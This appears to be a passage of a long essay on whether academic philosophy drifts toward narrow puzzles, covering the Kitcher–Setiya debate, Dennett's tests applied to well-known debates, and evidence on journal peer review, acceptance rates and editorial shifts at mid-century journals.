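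Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who admires Dewey, is more worried about the questions that philosophers neglect. Kieran Setiya reviewed Kitcher's book *What's the Use of Philosophy?* in the London Review of Books in 2023, and the two then argued in its letters pages. The book opens with an allegory about pianists who give up performing music and compete at technical exercises, such as playing Multi-Scale 937 in under 7 minutes 10 seconds. Kitcher wants philosophers to help scientists, address social problems, and offer broad pictures of human life that draw on several disciplines. In his letter he asks Setiya to imagine medical researchers stopping all their current work and counting people's daily steps for fifty years. The results might be true and even interesting, but they would not justify the lost research. A topic could therefore pass both of Dennett's tests and still, by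 Kitcher's standard, displace too much other work.

Setiya disputes the facts. Kitcher traces the trouble to conceptual analysis, but Setiya replies that most philosophers abandoned it decades ago. He adds that in recent years only about 10% of advertised jobs have been in metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language, compared with more than 30% in moral, social and political philosophy. He also points out that the complaint is old, since a 1977 *New York Times* profile of the logician Saul Kripke already described philosophy as too arcane for laymen.

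These figures don't settle the matter, because Kitcher was complaining about articles in prominent journals, on topics such as "A's defence of Y-ism against B's version of the Z-objection". Job advertisements show which fields departments want to cover, and a political philosopher can write that kind of article as easily as a metaphysician can. Setiya also describes recent doctoral theses at his own department, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as "a fair picture" of what philosophers do. Leiter Reports (2023) disputes this, calling the department the narrowest of those in the top ten that are also excellent in the core areas.

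Setiya mainly argues that pure philosophy is valuable in itself because it satisfies curiosity about questions that the sciences cannot answer. He compares it to music, which does not have to meet non-musical needs. In his example, a cup is on top of a saucer, and the saucer is underneath the cup. If these are two relations, why do they always occur together? If they are one, is it "on top of", "underneath", or something for which we have no word? A beginner can see this problem at once, although nobody outside philosophy needs the answer.

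If Setiya is right, failing the outsider test is no objection to a puzzle. But someone who enjoyed chmess could defend it in the same way. Setiya grants in his letter that not all knowledge matters equally and that philosophers have to make trade-offs, so he needs a way to distinguish the cup and saucer puzzle from chmess. His best option is probably to say that the cup and saucer puzzle is about how words relate to the world, while chmess is about a rule Dennett made up.

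In his 2014 book *Empty Ideas*, Peter Unger argues that mainstream philosophers of the past fifty years have said almost nothing substantial about concrete reality. First Things' *Empty Ideas* passes on a reviewer's explanation that an idea is "empty" in Unger's sense if it is necessarily true or necessarily false, and doubts that this is a problem. On that reading, Unger's standard cannot separate chess from chmess, since the truths about both follow necessarily from the rules. It would also count all of pure mathematics as empty. An empty idea may still be very useful, so even if Unger's charge is correct, it gives little support to Dennett's.

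Boghossian and Lindsay (2017) adapt the analogy in *Chmess, Abiding Significance, and Rabbit Holes*. They argue that some philosophical projects are related to reality only tangentially. These projects "nick reality" and then go off on a path of their own. This describes most philosophical literatures better than Dennett's original example does, because few philosophers begin with an arbitrary rule. They usually begin with a question that other people also ask, and it is hard to say when they left it behind.

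### Three literatures put to the tests

Nobody seems to have run Dennett's tests formally, so applying them takes judgement. Even so, they give quite different results for three well-known debates.

The original Gettier cases pass the beginner test easily, but the clauses about misleading defeaters mostly fail it. The outsider test is harder to apply. Legal theorists borrowed the idea of sensitivity, and psychologists have run experiments on Gettier cases, but neither group needed a correct definition of knowledge. Dennett thinks much of this work is what he calls auto-anthropology, in which philosophers study their own concepts as an anthropologist would study a tribe's. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that he doesn't object to this if people know they are doing it. His model is Patrick Hayes, who tried to turn his own common-sense ideas about liquids into axioms so that he could build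 a robot that understood liquids as people do. Hayes knew that the resulting theory was false, since it ruled out siphons. By this standard, the definitions of knowledge might be reasonable descriptions of how people think about knowing, even if they fail as theories of knowledge itself.

Harry Frankfurt's cases concern free will. Many people believe that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do something and is ready to force him if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

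The underlying question, whether it is fair to blame people who had no alternative, passes both tests. Courts, parents and theologians all care about it, and John Locke discussed a similar case in the seventeenth century, about a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. But the debate soon became more intricate. Critics asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, then the decision is determined, and anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently. In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a case in which a process in a man's brain will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment unless he decides to do so on his own at that same moment. Philosophers then argued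 about whether such a process is possible.

Few people outside philosophy would care about that process for its own sake. They might care indirectly, because if no case of this kind works, Frankfurt has not refuted the principle about blame. The result of the outsider test therefore depends on how much of the background one explains. This defence of the later replies holds only if a reply could change what we should think about blame, and by the tenth version of the example most readers will have made up their minds on other grounds.

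The trolley problem easily passes both tests. Philippa Foot introduced it in a 1967 paper about abortion. In her case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workers on one track towards one worker on another, and most people think he may do so. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a bystander on a footbridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it, and most people think he may not push him. Students understand the contrast immediately. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars published in 2018, collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

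This popularity doesn't show that the philosophers' later work on trolleys was worth doing. Thomson's 1985 paper includes a case where the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one man's body didn't stop it. Others added more elaborate layouts, looking for a principle that would fit the verdict in every case. Psychologists who use the basic cases as an experimental tool don't need that principle, and most engineers who design cars are more concerned with brakes and sensors. Because the tests measure whether people find a puzzle engaging, they can also pass puzzles that don't merit philosophical study, such as crosswords.

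Philosophical Disquisitions gives a less famous example. Its author had written papers on originalism, the theory that a legal text's meaning is fixed when it is ratified. American lawyers care a great deal about originalism, so the topic passes the outsider test. Yet he felt that much of his work on it involved playing with an arbitrary set of concepts, and he was not sure it had any value. A topic can therefore pass the test even when a paper on it fails, and a philosopher can always defend a paper by describing its topic more broadly.

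### Puzzles that paid off later

Russell would have thought it a mistake to judge puzzles by whether outsiders care about them. In "On Denoting" (1905), he wrote that puzzles serve much the same purpose in logic as experiments do in physics. One of his puzzles was about the sentence "the present King of France is bald". France has no king, so he is neither among the bald things nor among the things that are not bald, and it seems that neither the sentence nor its denial is true. Russell's solution was to read the sentence as claiming that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. That claim is false because there is no such king, so its denial is true. The same analysis explained how we can truly say that something does not exist. Nobody needed to know whether the king was bald, but the puzzle was a way to test theories of language, much as timing a ball rolling down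 a ramp can test a theory of motion.

This argument defends studying a puzzle as a way to test a theory that matters for other reasons. It wouldn't justify studying chmess, since nothing else depends on how its king moves. It justifies work on the Gettier repairs only if a theory of knowledge is worth having, which is part of what the critics dispute.

A more practical defence is that abstract work sometimes becomes useful long afterwards. Russell discovered a contradiction in the logic of sets in 1901, and the attempt to make the foundations of mathematics secure eventually led David Hilbert to ask for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given logical formula is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no such method exists. Turing's proof required him to define exactly what a mechanical method is, and he described a single machine that could carry out all of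 them. Computer scientists still treat his description as a foundation of their subject.

But this example doesn't show that the work would have failed Dennett's tests. The problems passed the outsider test because Hilbert and many other mathematicians cared about them from the start.

The history of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, is a better example. Russell and A. N. Whitehead had used a logic in which an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, the same rule that ruined Hempel's definition of temperature. In 1912 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis objected that this is not what we mean by saying one thing implies another, and he later developed a logic of necessity to replace it. In the 1950s Arthur Prior built a similar logic for "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that", partly to reconstruct an ancient Greek argument about fate. Moore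 could have recognised both as problems that came from what other philosophers had said, and it is hard to think of anyone outside philosophy and logic who would have cared about them.

In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to check programs that are meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems. Temporal logic can express requirements like "every request will eventually receive an answer". Pnueli won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1996. The models engineers use for these checks are named after Kripke. According to the London Review of Books, he was 17 when he proved a new result in modal logic by building a mathematical model of possible worlds.

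This work would probably have failed the outsider test in 1955. It might have passed the beginner test, because students who meet Russell's rule about "if" for the first time usually find it as odd as Lewis did. If so, the beginner test gave the better prediction, but one case is not enough to prefer it in general.

Kitcher's reply to stories like this is that defenders of puzzle work must show that other researchers would not have reached the same insight as quickly without it. Pnueli adopted a logic that already existed, so philosophers presumably saved him some time. But computer scientists had a strong reason to invent something like it, and might have done so within a few years.

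### What a base rate would show

A few successes like temporal logic can justify studying many puzzles that lead nowhere. If one puzzle in a thousand is worth two thousand times the effort of studying a single puzzle, then the thousand together repay the effort spent on them twice over, even if the other 999 are worth nothing. A critic would do better to argue that we can often tell in advance which puzzles will fail, because studying so many failures makes sense only if nobody can pick them out beforehand.

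Dennett says that if you let a thousand flowers bloom, you should count on 995 of them to wilt, but this is a figure of speech. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 puzzles prove worth studying, and that Dennett's tests reject 4 of those 10 and 90% of the other 990.

| Result of the tests | Paid off | Did not pay off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 6 | 99 | about 1 in 18 |
| Failed | 4 | 891 | about 1 in 224 |

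With these numbers, a puzzle that passes the tests is about thirteen times more likely to pay off than one that fails. Abandoning the 895 puzzles that fail would save the cost of studying them but lose 4 of the 10 successes, so it would be worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 224 times the cost of studying a puzzle. If half of those 4 successes would have come just as soon without the philosophers, as Kitcher suspects may often happen, the figure doubles to about 448.

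Researchers could estimate the real rates by drawing a random sample of articles from a collection such as Weatherson's, limited to those published between, for example, 1950 and 1970. They would ask present-day undergraduates and outsiders to judge a plain summary of each article, without telling them what the article led to. Then they would trace which articles people outside the debate had used, and ask historians of the relevant fields how long each result would have taken to arrive by another route. The sample must be random because defenders who work backwards from Pnueli, or critics who start with the oddest titles, would find only cases that support their own side.

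The sample would still miss some benefits. George Boole published his algebra of logic in the mid-nineteenth century, but Claude Shannon did not apply it to electrical switching circuits until 1937, so an article from 1970 may not have had enough time to prove useful. The sample could also miss a rare but valuable contribution. Dennett says that most of the philosophers around J. L. Austin in mid-twentieth-century Oxford have vanished without a trace, and deservedly. That circle included Paul Grice, whose account of how speakers suggest more than they literally say became a basic part of linguistics. Dennett can be right about most of the group even if Grice's contribution was worth more than the effort spent on all the forgotten papers.

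## What journal referees reward

A philosopher who wants to work on a puzzle, useful or not, has to get papers past journal editors and referees. If those editors and referees tend to prefer the wrong kind of paper, philosophy could drift even though everyone involved is trying to do good work.

### From submission to decision

At *Ergo*, an online philosophy journal, authors submit manuscripts without their names and can choose a section, such as ancient philosophy or feminist theory. According to Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, an area editor decides on each manuscript, consulting outside referees where appropriate, and the managing editors approve the decision except in extraordinary cases. The author doesn't know who the area editor and referees are, and they don't know who the author is.

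Most journals hide less than this. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, 17 of whom replied. About 90% of the journals hid the author's name from referees, but at about 81% the editor knew it. Nearly all the editors rejected some papers without consulting a referee (a *desk rejection*). They rejected an average of 22% of submissions this way, with a range of 2% to 65%.

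If a paper gets past this stage, the editor looks for referees. Half of the editors gave some thought to finding a referee who disagreed with the author, and 63% sometimes decided on the basis of a single report. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) invited 935 people to referee in 2024, and 443 agreed. Those who agree are probably more interested in the topic than those who refuse. A paper on a specialised debate may therefore mostly get referees who already think the debate is worthwhile, but this is a guess, since the journal's figures don't include people's reasons for agreeing or refusing.

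Referees recommend that the editor accept a paper, reject it, or invite the author to revise and resubmit it. Editors don't have to follow this advice, and 80% of those in Lee and Schunn's survey occasionally went against at least one referee. But a negative report counted for more than a positive one. About 40% of the editors never or rarely accepted a paper that had received a negative report, while only 20% said they did not reject papers that had received a positive one.

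Leading journals hardly ever accept a paper without revisions. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), Brian Weatherson estimated that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted about 90% of its revised papers the year before. An author the journal invites to revise therefore has a very good chance of publication and a strong reason to make every change the referees ask for.

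Referees' decisions affect philosophers' careers. Levy (2023) explains in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* that departments hire on the basis of publications, and that philosophers who want tenure, a permanent post, have to keep publishing. People without secure jobs know that a paper in a prestigious journal improves their chances. Other things count too. De Cruz's *Prestige Bias* argues that a main criterion for hiring seems to be the prestige of the department where a candidate took their doctorate. But early success in publishing tends to lead to more. Bright and Heesen point out that someone whose article has done well finds it easier to persuade an editor to take a chance on the next one.

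### Acceptance rates and waiting times

The most competitive philosophy journals accept about one paper in fifty. PJIP (2024), a website that collects data on philosophy journals, gives acceptance rates for 2023 of 1.5% at *Ethics*, 2.2% at the *Philosophical Review* and 3.3% at *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. But the average for the 50 journals with figures was 21.1%, so a philosopher who has a competent paper and doesn't mind where it appears has a much better chance. Some newer figures, and one from an older group of submissions, are:

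| Journal | Papers counted | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | submitted in 2022 | 510 | 10 (2%) |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | March to May 2024 | 238 | 4 (under 2%) |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | 2024 | 607 | 10% |
| *Political Philosophy* | 2024 | 374 | 7% |

The *Ethics* figures come from a Daily Nous comment citing the journal's editorial report. The next two rows come from *The Journal of Philosophy* and *BJPS*. The editor of *Political Philosophy* supplied its figures for Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)*.

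In the first half of 2025 the *Journal of Philosophy* received 403 submissions and by 1 July had accepted one of them. Daily Nous noted that this looked worse than it was. Editors were still considering 108 of the papers and had asked for revisions to nine others. Weatherson expected about nine to be accepted eventually, and was mildly surprised that the journal had accepted even one without revisions. The 192 desk rejections are more informative, because they mean that nearly half of the papers never reached a referee, so for many authors the editor's taste matters more than any referee's.

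Acceptance rates based on authors' own reports can be too high. The American Philosophical Association (APA) asks authors to record what happened to their submissions, and its page for the *Journal of Philosophy* shows an acceptance rate of 21.55%, more than ten times the journal's own figure for spring 2024. The two figures cover different periods, but authors are also probably more likely to report acceptances than rejections.

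Authors normally send a paper to one journal at a time, so delays add up. PJIP found that a desk rejection took 14 days on average and a decision after outside review took 95. In 2024, BJPS took 71 days to reject a paper with reports and 78 to ask for major revisions. *Political Philosophy* made 99% of its decisions within three months. But Daily Nous' *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* reports that *Utilitas*, a journal for work on utilitarianism, had to pause submissions because of a reviewing backlog. One commenter on Daily Nous recalled losing more than a year at key times on the job market by trying to get papers into a "big" journal.

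### How far referees agree

If a second pair of referees would often have reached a different verdict, we can infer less about a paper from its rejection. There is little evidence on how often this happens in philosophy. Lee and Schunn noted in 2011 that researchers had largely left philosophy out of the vast literature on peer review. In the studies they cite from other fields, referees accepted the same criteria, but their agreement on whether a manuscript met them was low enough that psychologists would rate it "poor". Lee and Schunn give no rate of agreement for philosophy.

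Lee and Schunn compared the tone of philosophers' and psychologists' reviews. Two people who did not know the study's hypothesis rated 423 reviews of papers submitted to a cognitive science conference in 2007. Philosophy and psychology reviews contained similar amounts of praise and criticism overall, but 13% of the philosophy reviews contained an inflammatory remark, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews. The conference also rejected about 41% of the philosophy papers and only 20% of the psychology papers, although it had no quota. Lee and Schunn suggest that a culture of negative evaluation may be partly responsible. The philosophy papers may also have been worse, or philosophers may have sent their best work elsewhere.

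The best experiments on agreement come from a machine learning conference, NeurIPS. In 2021 its organisers had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about 23% of these papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the organisers ran the process again. According to NeurIPS, one committee accepted 206 of the 882 papers, the other accepted 195, and they disagreed about 203, so only 99 papers were accepted by both. That is more than the 45 or so expected if they had chosen at random, but a paper accepted by one committee still had only about an even chance with the other.

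Levy argues that evidence of this kind shows only that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary, and that journals may still be selecting excellent papers. The NeurIPS numbers fit his view surprisingly well. Suppose 400 of the 882 papers were equally excellent, and each committee picked about 200 of them at random. On average, they would accept about 100 of the same papers, which is almost exactly what happened, and neither would accept a weak one. But the numbers also fit the conclusion many people would draw, that the committees were bad at recognising good papers and made many mistakes about papers that differed a lot in quality. Comparing two committees' decisions can't show which explanation is right.

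Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, also denies that low agreement is damning. One reason to agree is that editors may want referees who notice different things. An editor who picks a logician and a historian, for example, should not expect their reports to match. In Lee and Schunn's survey, 38% of editors gave some thought to choosing referees whose viewpoints differed from each other.

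But differences between referees make it harder to pick out the very best work. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that half the variation in reviewers' scores at the 2014 NeurIPS conference was subjective. Suppose that half the variance in philosophy referees' scores is random noise, that quality and noise are both normally distributed, and that a journal accepts the top 5% of papers by score.

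If a journal accepted the top-scoring 5% of papers and the scores measured quality perfectly, the accepted papers would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores also include noise that varies as much as quality does, they are about 1.4 times as spread out as quality, and the accepted papers score about 2.9 standard deviations of quality above the mean. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the accepted papers are only about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average paper. This shortfall is an example of regressional Goodhart. The accepted papers are still much better on average than the submissions, but the journal accepts only about 40% of the papers whose quality is in the top 5%.

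Averaging two independent scores would raise the figure from 1.5 to about 1.7. But if some of the apparent noise is reasonable disagreement about what makes a paper good, there may be no single top 5% to find, and the calculation would be misleading. A wrongly rejected paper also usually doesn't disappear, since its author can send it to another journal. The greater harm is probably to people who treat the journal's name as a precise measure of a candidate's ability.

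### Whether caution pays

Random errors by referees would make publication less fair, but they would push philosophy in a particular direction only if referees repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell complains that they "systematically overweight (often idiosyncratic) judgments about whether the argument is successful", as quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023). The commenter was answering a referee who had apparently rejected nearly all of some fifty papers. That referee replied that discussing rejections with colleagues and reading other people's reports had regularly confirmed those judgements.

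Hardly any philosophical argument persuades everyone, so a referee who rejects papers with doubtful steps will tend to reject papers with many steps. Suppose each contestable claim in a paper has a 10% chance of making a given referee reject it, and two referees must both approve. A paper with one such claim gets past each referee 90% of the time and past both 81% of the time. With five claims the chance of getting past both falls to 35%, and with ten to 12%. If philosophers submit equal numbers of one-claim and ten-claim papers, the journal will publish nearly seven of the first for every one of the second, even if no referee is biased against ambitious papers.

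Some of this depends on how the referees' objections are related and on how the editor combines their reports:

| Contestable claims | Both must approve, independent objections | Both must approve, identical objections | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 35% | 59% | 83% |
| 10 | 12% | 35% | 58% |

The last column assumes independent objections. Narrow papers do better in every column, but their advantage over ten-claim papers shrinks from nearly 7:1 to less than 2:1 when a single approval is enough. In Lee and Schunn's survey, 40% of editors rarely or never accepted a paper after a negative review, while the others sometimes did. Economics journals seem to be stricter. Ivo Welch reports in *Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more?* that one negative opinion is usually enough for them to reject a paper.

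The difference matters more to someone who needs a job soon. Under the strict rule, and with new referees each time, a one-claim paper needs about 1.2 submissions on average and a ten-claim paper about 8.2. If each submission takes the 95 days that PJIP reports for outside review, the one-claim paper takes about four months to be accepted and the ten-claim paper more than two years. A young philosopher could work this out or copy the papers that seem to get published.

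However, the calculation leaves out the opposite risk, that a referee rejects a narrow paper as trivial. If each referee had a 34% chance of rejecting the one-claim paper for that reason and no chance of rejecting the five-claim paper for it, the two papers would be equally likely to get through. The Journal of Philosophy asks for "sustained, original contributions to meaningful debates", so its editors at least intend to reject trivial papers. No journal seems to have published the figures that would show which risk is greater.

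In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and factual statements that Ayer relied on, and argued that our beliefs are tested against experience together, as a web. A commenter on Daily Nous called the paper sloppy in many ways but imaginative, and doubted that a journal would accept it now. Kenny Easwaran replied that, as a referee, he hopes he would have told Quine to shorten the earlier sections and keep the one about the web, which he finds the eye-opening part. But he acknowledged that people find it easier to engage with arguments and to ask for more precision in them. If that is typical, revision may improve the steps of an argument more reliably than the idea behind it.

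The evidence so far suggests drift much more than gaming. Another commenter wondered whether some philosophers deliberately put faults in their papers to distract referees from subtler ones. That would be gaming, but the commenter was speculating.

### When low acceptance rates earn credit

Departments sometimes cite a journal's acceptance rate in a tenure case as evidence that a candidate's paper is significant. The philosopher P. D. Magnus has pointed out that this measure would lose its value if it became popular. Scholars would send more papers to journals with low rates, and if those journals accepted the same number as before, their rates would fall further.

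Suppose a journal receives 600 papers a year and publishes 30, so its acceptance rate is 5%. Tenure committees then start to give extra credit for publishing in journals with low rates, and authors send in 300 more papers that have little chance of acceptance. If none of the new papers is good enough to get in, the journal publishes the same 30 articles and its editors have more work, but its rate falls to 3.3% and it looks more selective.

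If the extra submissions were as good as the others, the published papers might improve, but only slightly. Assuming, as before, that half of the variance in scores is noise, a fall in the acceptance rate from 5% to 3.3% would raise the average quality of accepted papers from 1.46 to 1.57 standard deviations above the mean. Whether or not the extra submissions were that good, a committee would be mistaken to read the lower rate as a sign of much higher standards.

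Acceptance rates don't have to fall when submissions rise. BJPS received 403 papers in 2011 and 607 in 2024, after a peak of 706 in 2020. Yet it accepted 10% of papers in 2024 and, as it reported at the time, also 10% in 2021. BJPS says its acceptance rate has stayed fairly stable while submissions have grown, so accepted papers wait a long time to appear in print, though it puts them online within a few weeks. The *Journal of Philosophy*, which publishes only about thirty papers a year, stopped taking new submissions on 16 January 2026 to work through a backlog of accepted papers, and expected to reopen on 17 August.

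These records show that submissions to one journal grew and that another had accepted more papers than it could quickly print, but they don't show why authors submitted what they did. Magnus's claim that authors seek out journals with low acceptance rates is plausible, but it remains a prediction.

The scarcity is also partly a choice. Some commenters on Daily Nous wanted journals to move online and publish more. Jamie Dreier, a founding editor of an online journal, replied that the main costs of running one are typesetting and paying a manager. Easwaran thought readers' attention was scarcer. If people can read a hundred papers a year from a journal, that number stays the same whether authors submit 200 or 5,000.

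### The search for evidence of narrowing

There is little direct evidence that referees narrow the range of topics philosophers write about, but it is easier to show that editors do. The Journal of Philosophy does not publish primarily historical papers and is not currently considering experimental philosophy, which has tested the Gettier verdicts on ordinary people. This policy is public, and authors can send such papers elsewhere. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen 2017), which studies *Mind* in the twentieth century, comes closest to documenting a bias against whole approaches, but its evidence, too, is about changes in editorial policy.

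Other evidence is anecdotal. A commenter on Daily Nous claimed that *Mind* had gone almost forty years without a paper on aesthetics. If that is right, the reason may be that philosophers of art stopped sending their work there. Another commenter said that referees became much nastier when he switched from left-wing to right-wing conclusions about economic justice. Someone else agreed there was a political bias but thought it favoured centrist liberals over both socialists and the right. These reports conflict about the direction of the bias, and each comes from an author with a stake in the answer.

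Measuring narrowing would require comparing what philosophers submit with what journals accept. Journals could do this, because some already make the same comparison for other features of a paper. BJPS reports that papers with more than one author made up 24% of its submissions in 2024 and 32% of its acceptances, and they did at least as well in every earlier year since 2011. The journal accepts few papers each year, but the pattern is steady. It doesn't show that referees favour co-authorship itself, since two people may write a better paper than one.

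A similar table for topics would be more useful here. *Ergo* already sorts submissions by area, so its editors could count desk rejections and rejections after review in each one. To test the prediction about cautious papers, someone could ask readers who don't know the outcomes to count the contestable claims in a sample of submissions. If papers with more claims were rejected no more often than others of similar quality, the argument that referees reward caution would be in doubt. Even a clear result would not account for the papers that philosophers never wrote because they expected a rejection.

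### Whether to keep review before publication

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose that authors publish their work online as soon as they think it is ready. Other researchers would then comment, authors could post new versions, and journals would review the already-public papers and collect the best. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this. Heesen and Bright count the humanities as part of science, so their proposal covers philosophy.

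They judge the two systems by how efficiently each would produce knowledge. Their clearest argument is that review before publication slows research. It takes referees and editors away from their own research, and while a paper waits for a verdict, other people cannot build on it and may duplicate it. They find no benefit of such review that has clear empirical support, and they expect a system without it to sort good papers from bad and catch fraud about as well. They think the evidence is too weak to decide whether outsiders would lose a useful guarantee or whether anyone would read unknown authors. So their conclusion that abolition would be at least as good in every respect holds only for the respects in which there is enough evidence to judge.

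The worry about unknown authors is serious. Lee and Schunn describe a 1982 study in which researchers resubmitted articles to the highly prestigious psychology journals that had published them, using invented names from low-prestige institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, against a usual 80%, and the referees complained of serious flaws in method. If readers react to an author's affiliation like this, a graduate student gets a fairer reading from a referee who can't see her name than from strangers online, who may not read her at all. Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that Heesen and Bright overlook the cost of changing systems and the possibility that review helps avoid bias.

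Its defenders also say that review catches errors. One commenter on Daily Nous was grateful to a hostile referee who had greatly improved an article, despite still thinking some of the complaints were wrong. Catching a mistake before publication saves time for everyone who would have read the paper. But readers find mistakes after publication too. Church refuted Ayer's revised criterion in a book review, and Lewis found the gap in Ayer's earlier proof decades after it appeared. Nobody has measured how many errors referees catch in philosophy papers that later readers would have missed.

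Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) take the case against the present system further in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*. They argue that open, crowd-sourced review would sort papers better than a journal with one to three referees, because each paper would get more readers. Their argument uses jury theorems, which are mathematical results about groups that vote. In Condorcet's version, a question has a right answer, and voters judge independently and are right more than half the time on average. Adding voters then makes a majority more likely to be right. If each reader has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%.

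They add that this need not take more work. When a journal rejects a paper, the next journal normally starts again without the old reports, whereas public reviews would accumulate. They admit that they have only anecdotal evidence that enough people would volunteer, and that their argument would count in favour of journals if open review led to fewer reviews per paper.

The theorem depends on what readers can recognise. Arvan and colleagues assume that researchers are better than chance at judging quality and roughly agree on what it is, and they argue that journals need the same assumption. This is a fair reply to defenders of journals, but it doesn't answer critics who think the profession's standards have drifted. If readers share a taste for safe papers, their errors are not independent. Suppose that taste makes each reader 40% likely to judge an ambitious paper correctly, and their errors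 are otherwise independent. A majority of eleven will then be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single reader. More readers would reduce random noise in the scores, but would not remove a shared bias against papers that make many contestable claims.

Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* quotes a related argument from Katzav and Vaesen. They think persistent disagreement makes it unclear whether any approach reliably answers philosophy's main questions, so there seems to be no good reason for journals to prefer the standards of mainstream philosophers. This would support admitting more approaches, but it is less useful to an editor who has to choose thirty papers from several hundred, because any way of choosing relies on some standard.

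Levy is more interested in how people read than in replacing review. He starts with the accusation that a piece of philosophy is bullshit, which Harry Frankfurt defined as assertion made without regard for the truth. Levy thinks people usually make this accusation when they read uncharitably, without much effort to find a sensible interpretation. Reading with no charity can make a fairly clear text incomprehensible, and reading with slightly too little can turn a "revise and resubmit" into a rejection. A reader's charity depends on the text, but also on what they know about its author, where it appeared and what others have said about it.

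Levy thinks it is often rational to respond to these cues. In his view, a paper's quality depends partly on its context, so a journal that rejects an article it once published may have been right both times. He also warns referees against responding to successful hoaxes by becoming more suspicious, because research depends on trust.

If Levy is right, hiding the author's name has a drawback as well as a benefit. A referee who doesn't know that a strange paper comes from a careful thinker has less reason to work at understanding it, and may be more charitable to a paper in a familiar style. Later admiration for a paper is also weaker evidence that the referees chose well. Readers approach a paper in a famous journal with more charity and may find more in it, so the referees' decision helped to produce the admiration.

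## When new editors changed what journals published

If philosophy drifts because of what its gatekeepers like, journals should publish different work when their gatekeepers change, even without any new arguments. Something close to a test of this took place between the 1920s and the 1960s, when editors with different tastes took over several leading journals. Those journals came to publish little except analytic philosophy, the tradition of Moore, Russell and Wittgenstein, which concentrates on analysing language, concepts and arguments.

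### The *Philosophical Review* in 1948

Philosophers of the period often distinguished between *speculative* and *critical* philosophy. Speculative philosophers made broad claims about the universe and human nature that went beyond science and common sense. They included idealists, who thought reality was ultimately mental, and pragmatists such as Dewey. Critical philosophers, including the logical positivists and the analytic philosophers, mostly tried to clarify what people already knew.

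Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, used this distinction to classify full-length papers in the *Philosophical Review*, which they count among the three most influential English-language philosophy journals of the time. Adding up the entries in their appendix gives:

| Type of paper | 1944–47 | 1950–55 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 31 (51%) | 9 (9%) |
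| Critical | 19 (31%) | 63 (65%) |
| Historical | 11 (18%) | 25 (26%) |

The journal printed about as many of these papers per year in both periods, so speculative papers fell from nearly eight a year to one or two. The change began with the May 1948 issue, which opened with a translation of Gottlob Frege's "Sense and Reference". The last issue of that year included full-length papers on modern Indian philosophy, and the journal published no more of them until at least 2015.

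All the editors came from Cornell's philosophy department. Arthur Murphy became its chair in 1946, and the department hired two prominent analytic philosophers, Max Black that year and Norman Malcolm the next. Two older editors, both speculative philosophers, retired in 1948 and 1949. Murphy was also a speculative philosopher, but he wanted to combine the two approaches, which Katzav and Vaesen think may explain why he was willing to hire analytic philosophers. In 1952 the new editors promised the journal would not serve "any sect", so they may well have believed they were simply choosing good papers.

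Katzav and Vaesen classified the papers themselves, and they admit that they could have classified a few differently. But they would have had to misjudge many papers to produce a fall from 51% to 9%. In *Dewey and Pragmatism*, Weatherson checked their claim against his topic model. He reasons that if they are right, some topic should take up much of the *Philosophical Review* until the late 1940s and then shrink quickly. He found no such topic, but he doesn't conclude that they are wrong. His model groups articles by vocabulary, and speculative philosophers wrote about knowledge, ethics and religion too, so it could easily miss a change of approach.

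### The same change at different dates

Other journals changed later. Katzav, in *Analytic philosophy, 1925-1969*, found that papers that were neither analytic nor historical made up 40% to 50% of the *Journal of Philosophy* each year in the 1950s. The journal published 24 such papers in 1961 but only three, about 5% of the total, in 1962. Their share rose to 20% in 1963, then fell to 10% and then to about 5% for the rest of the decade.

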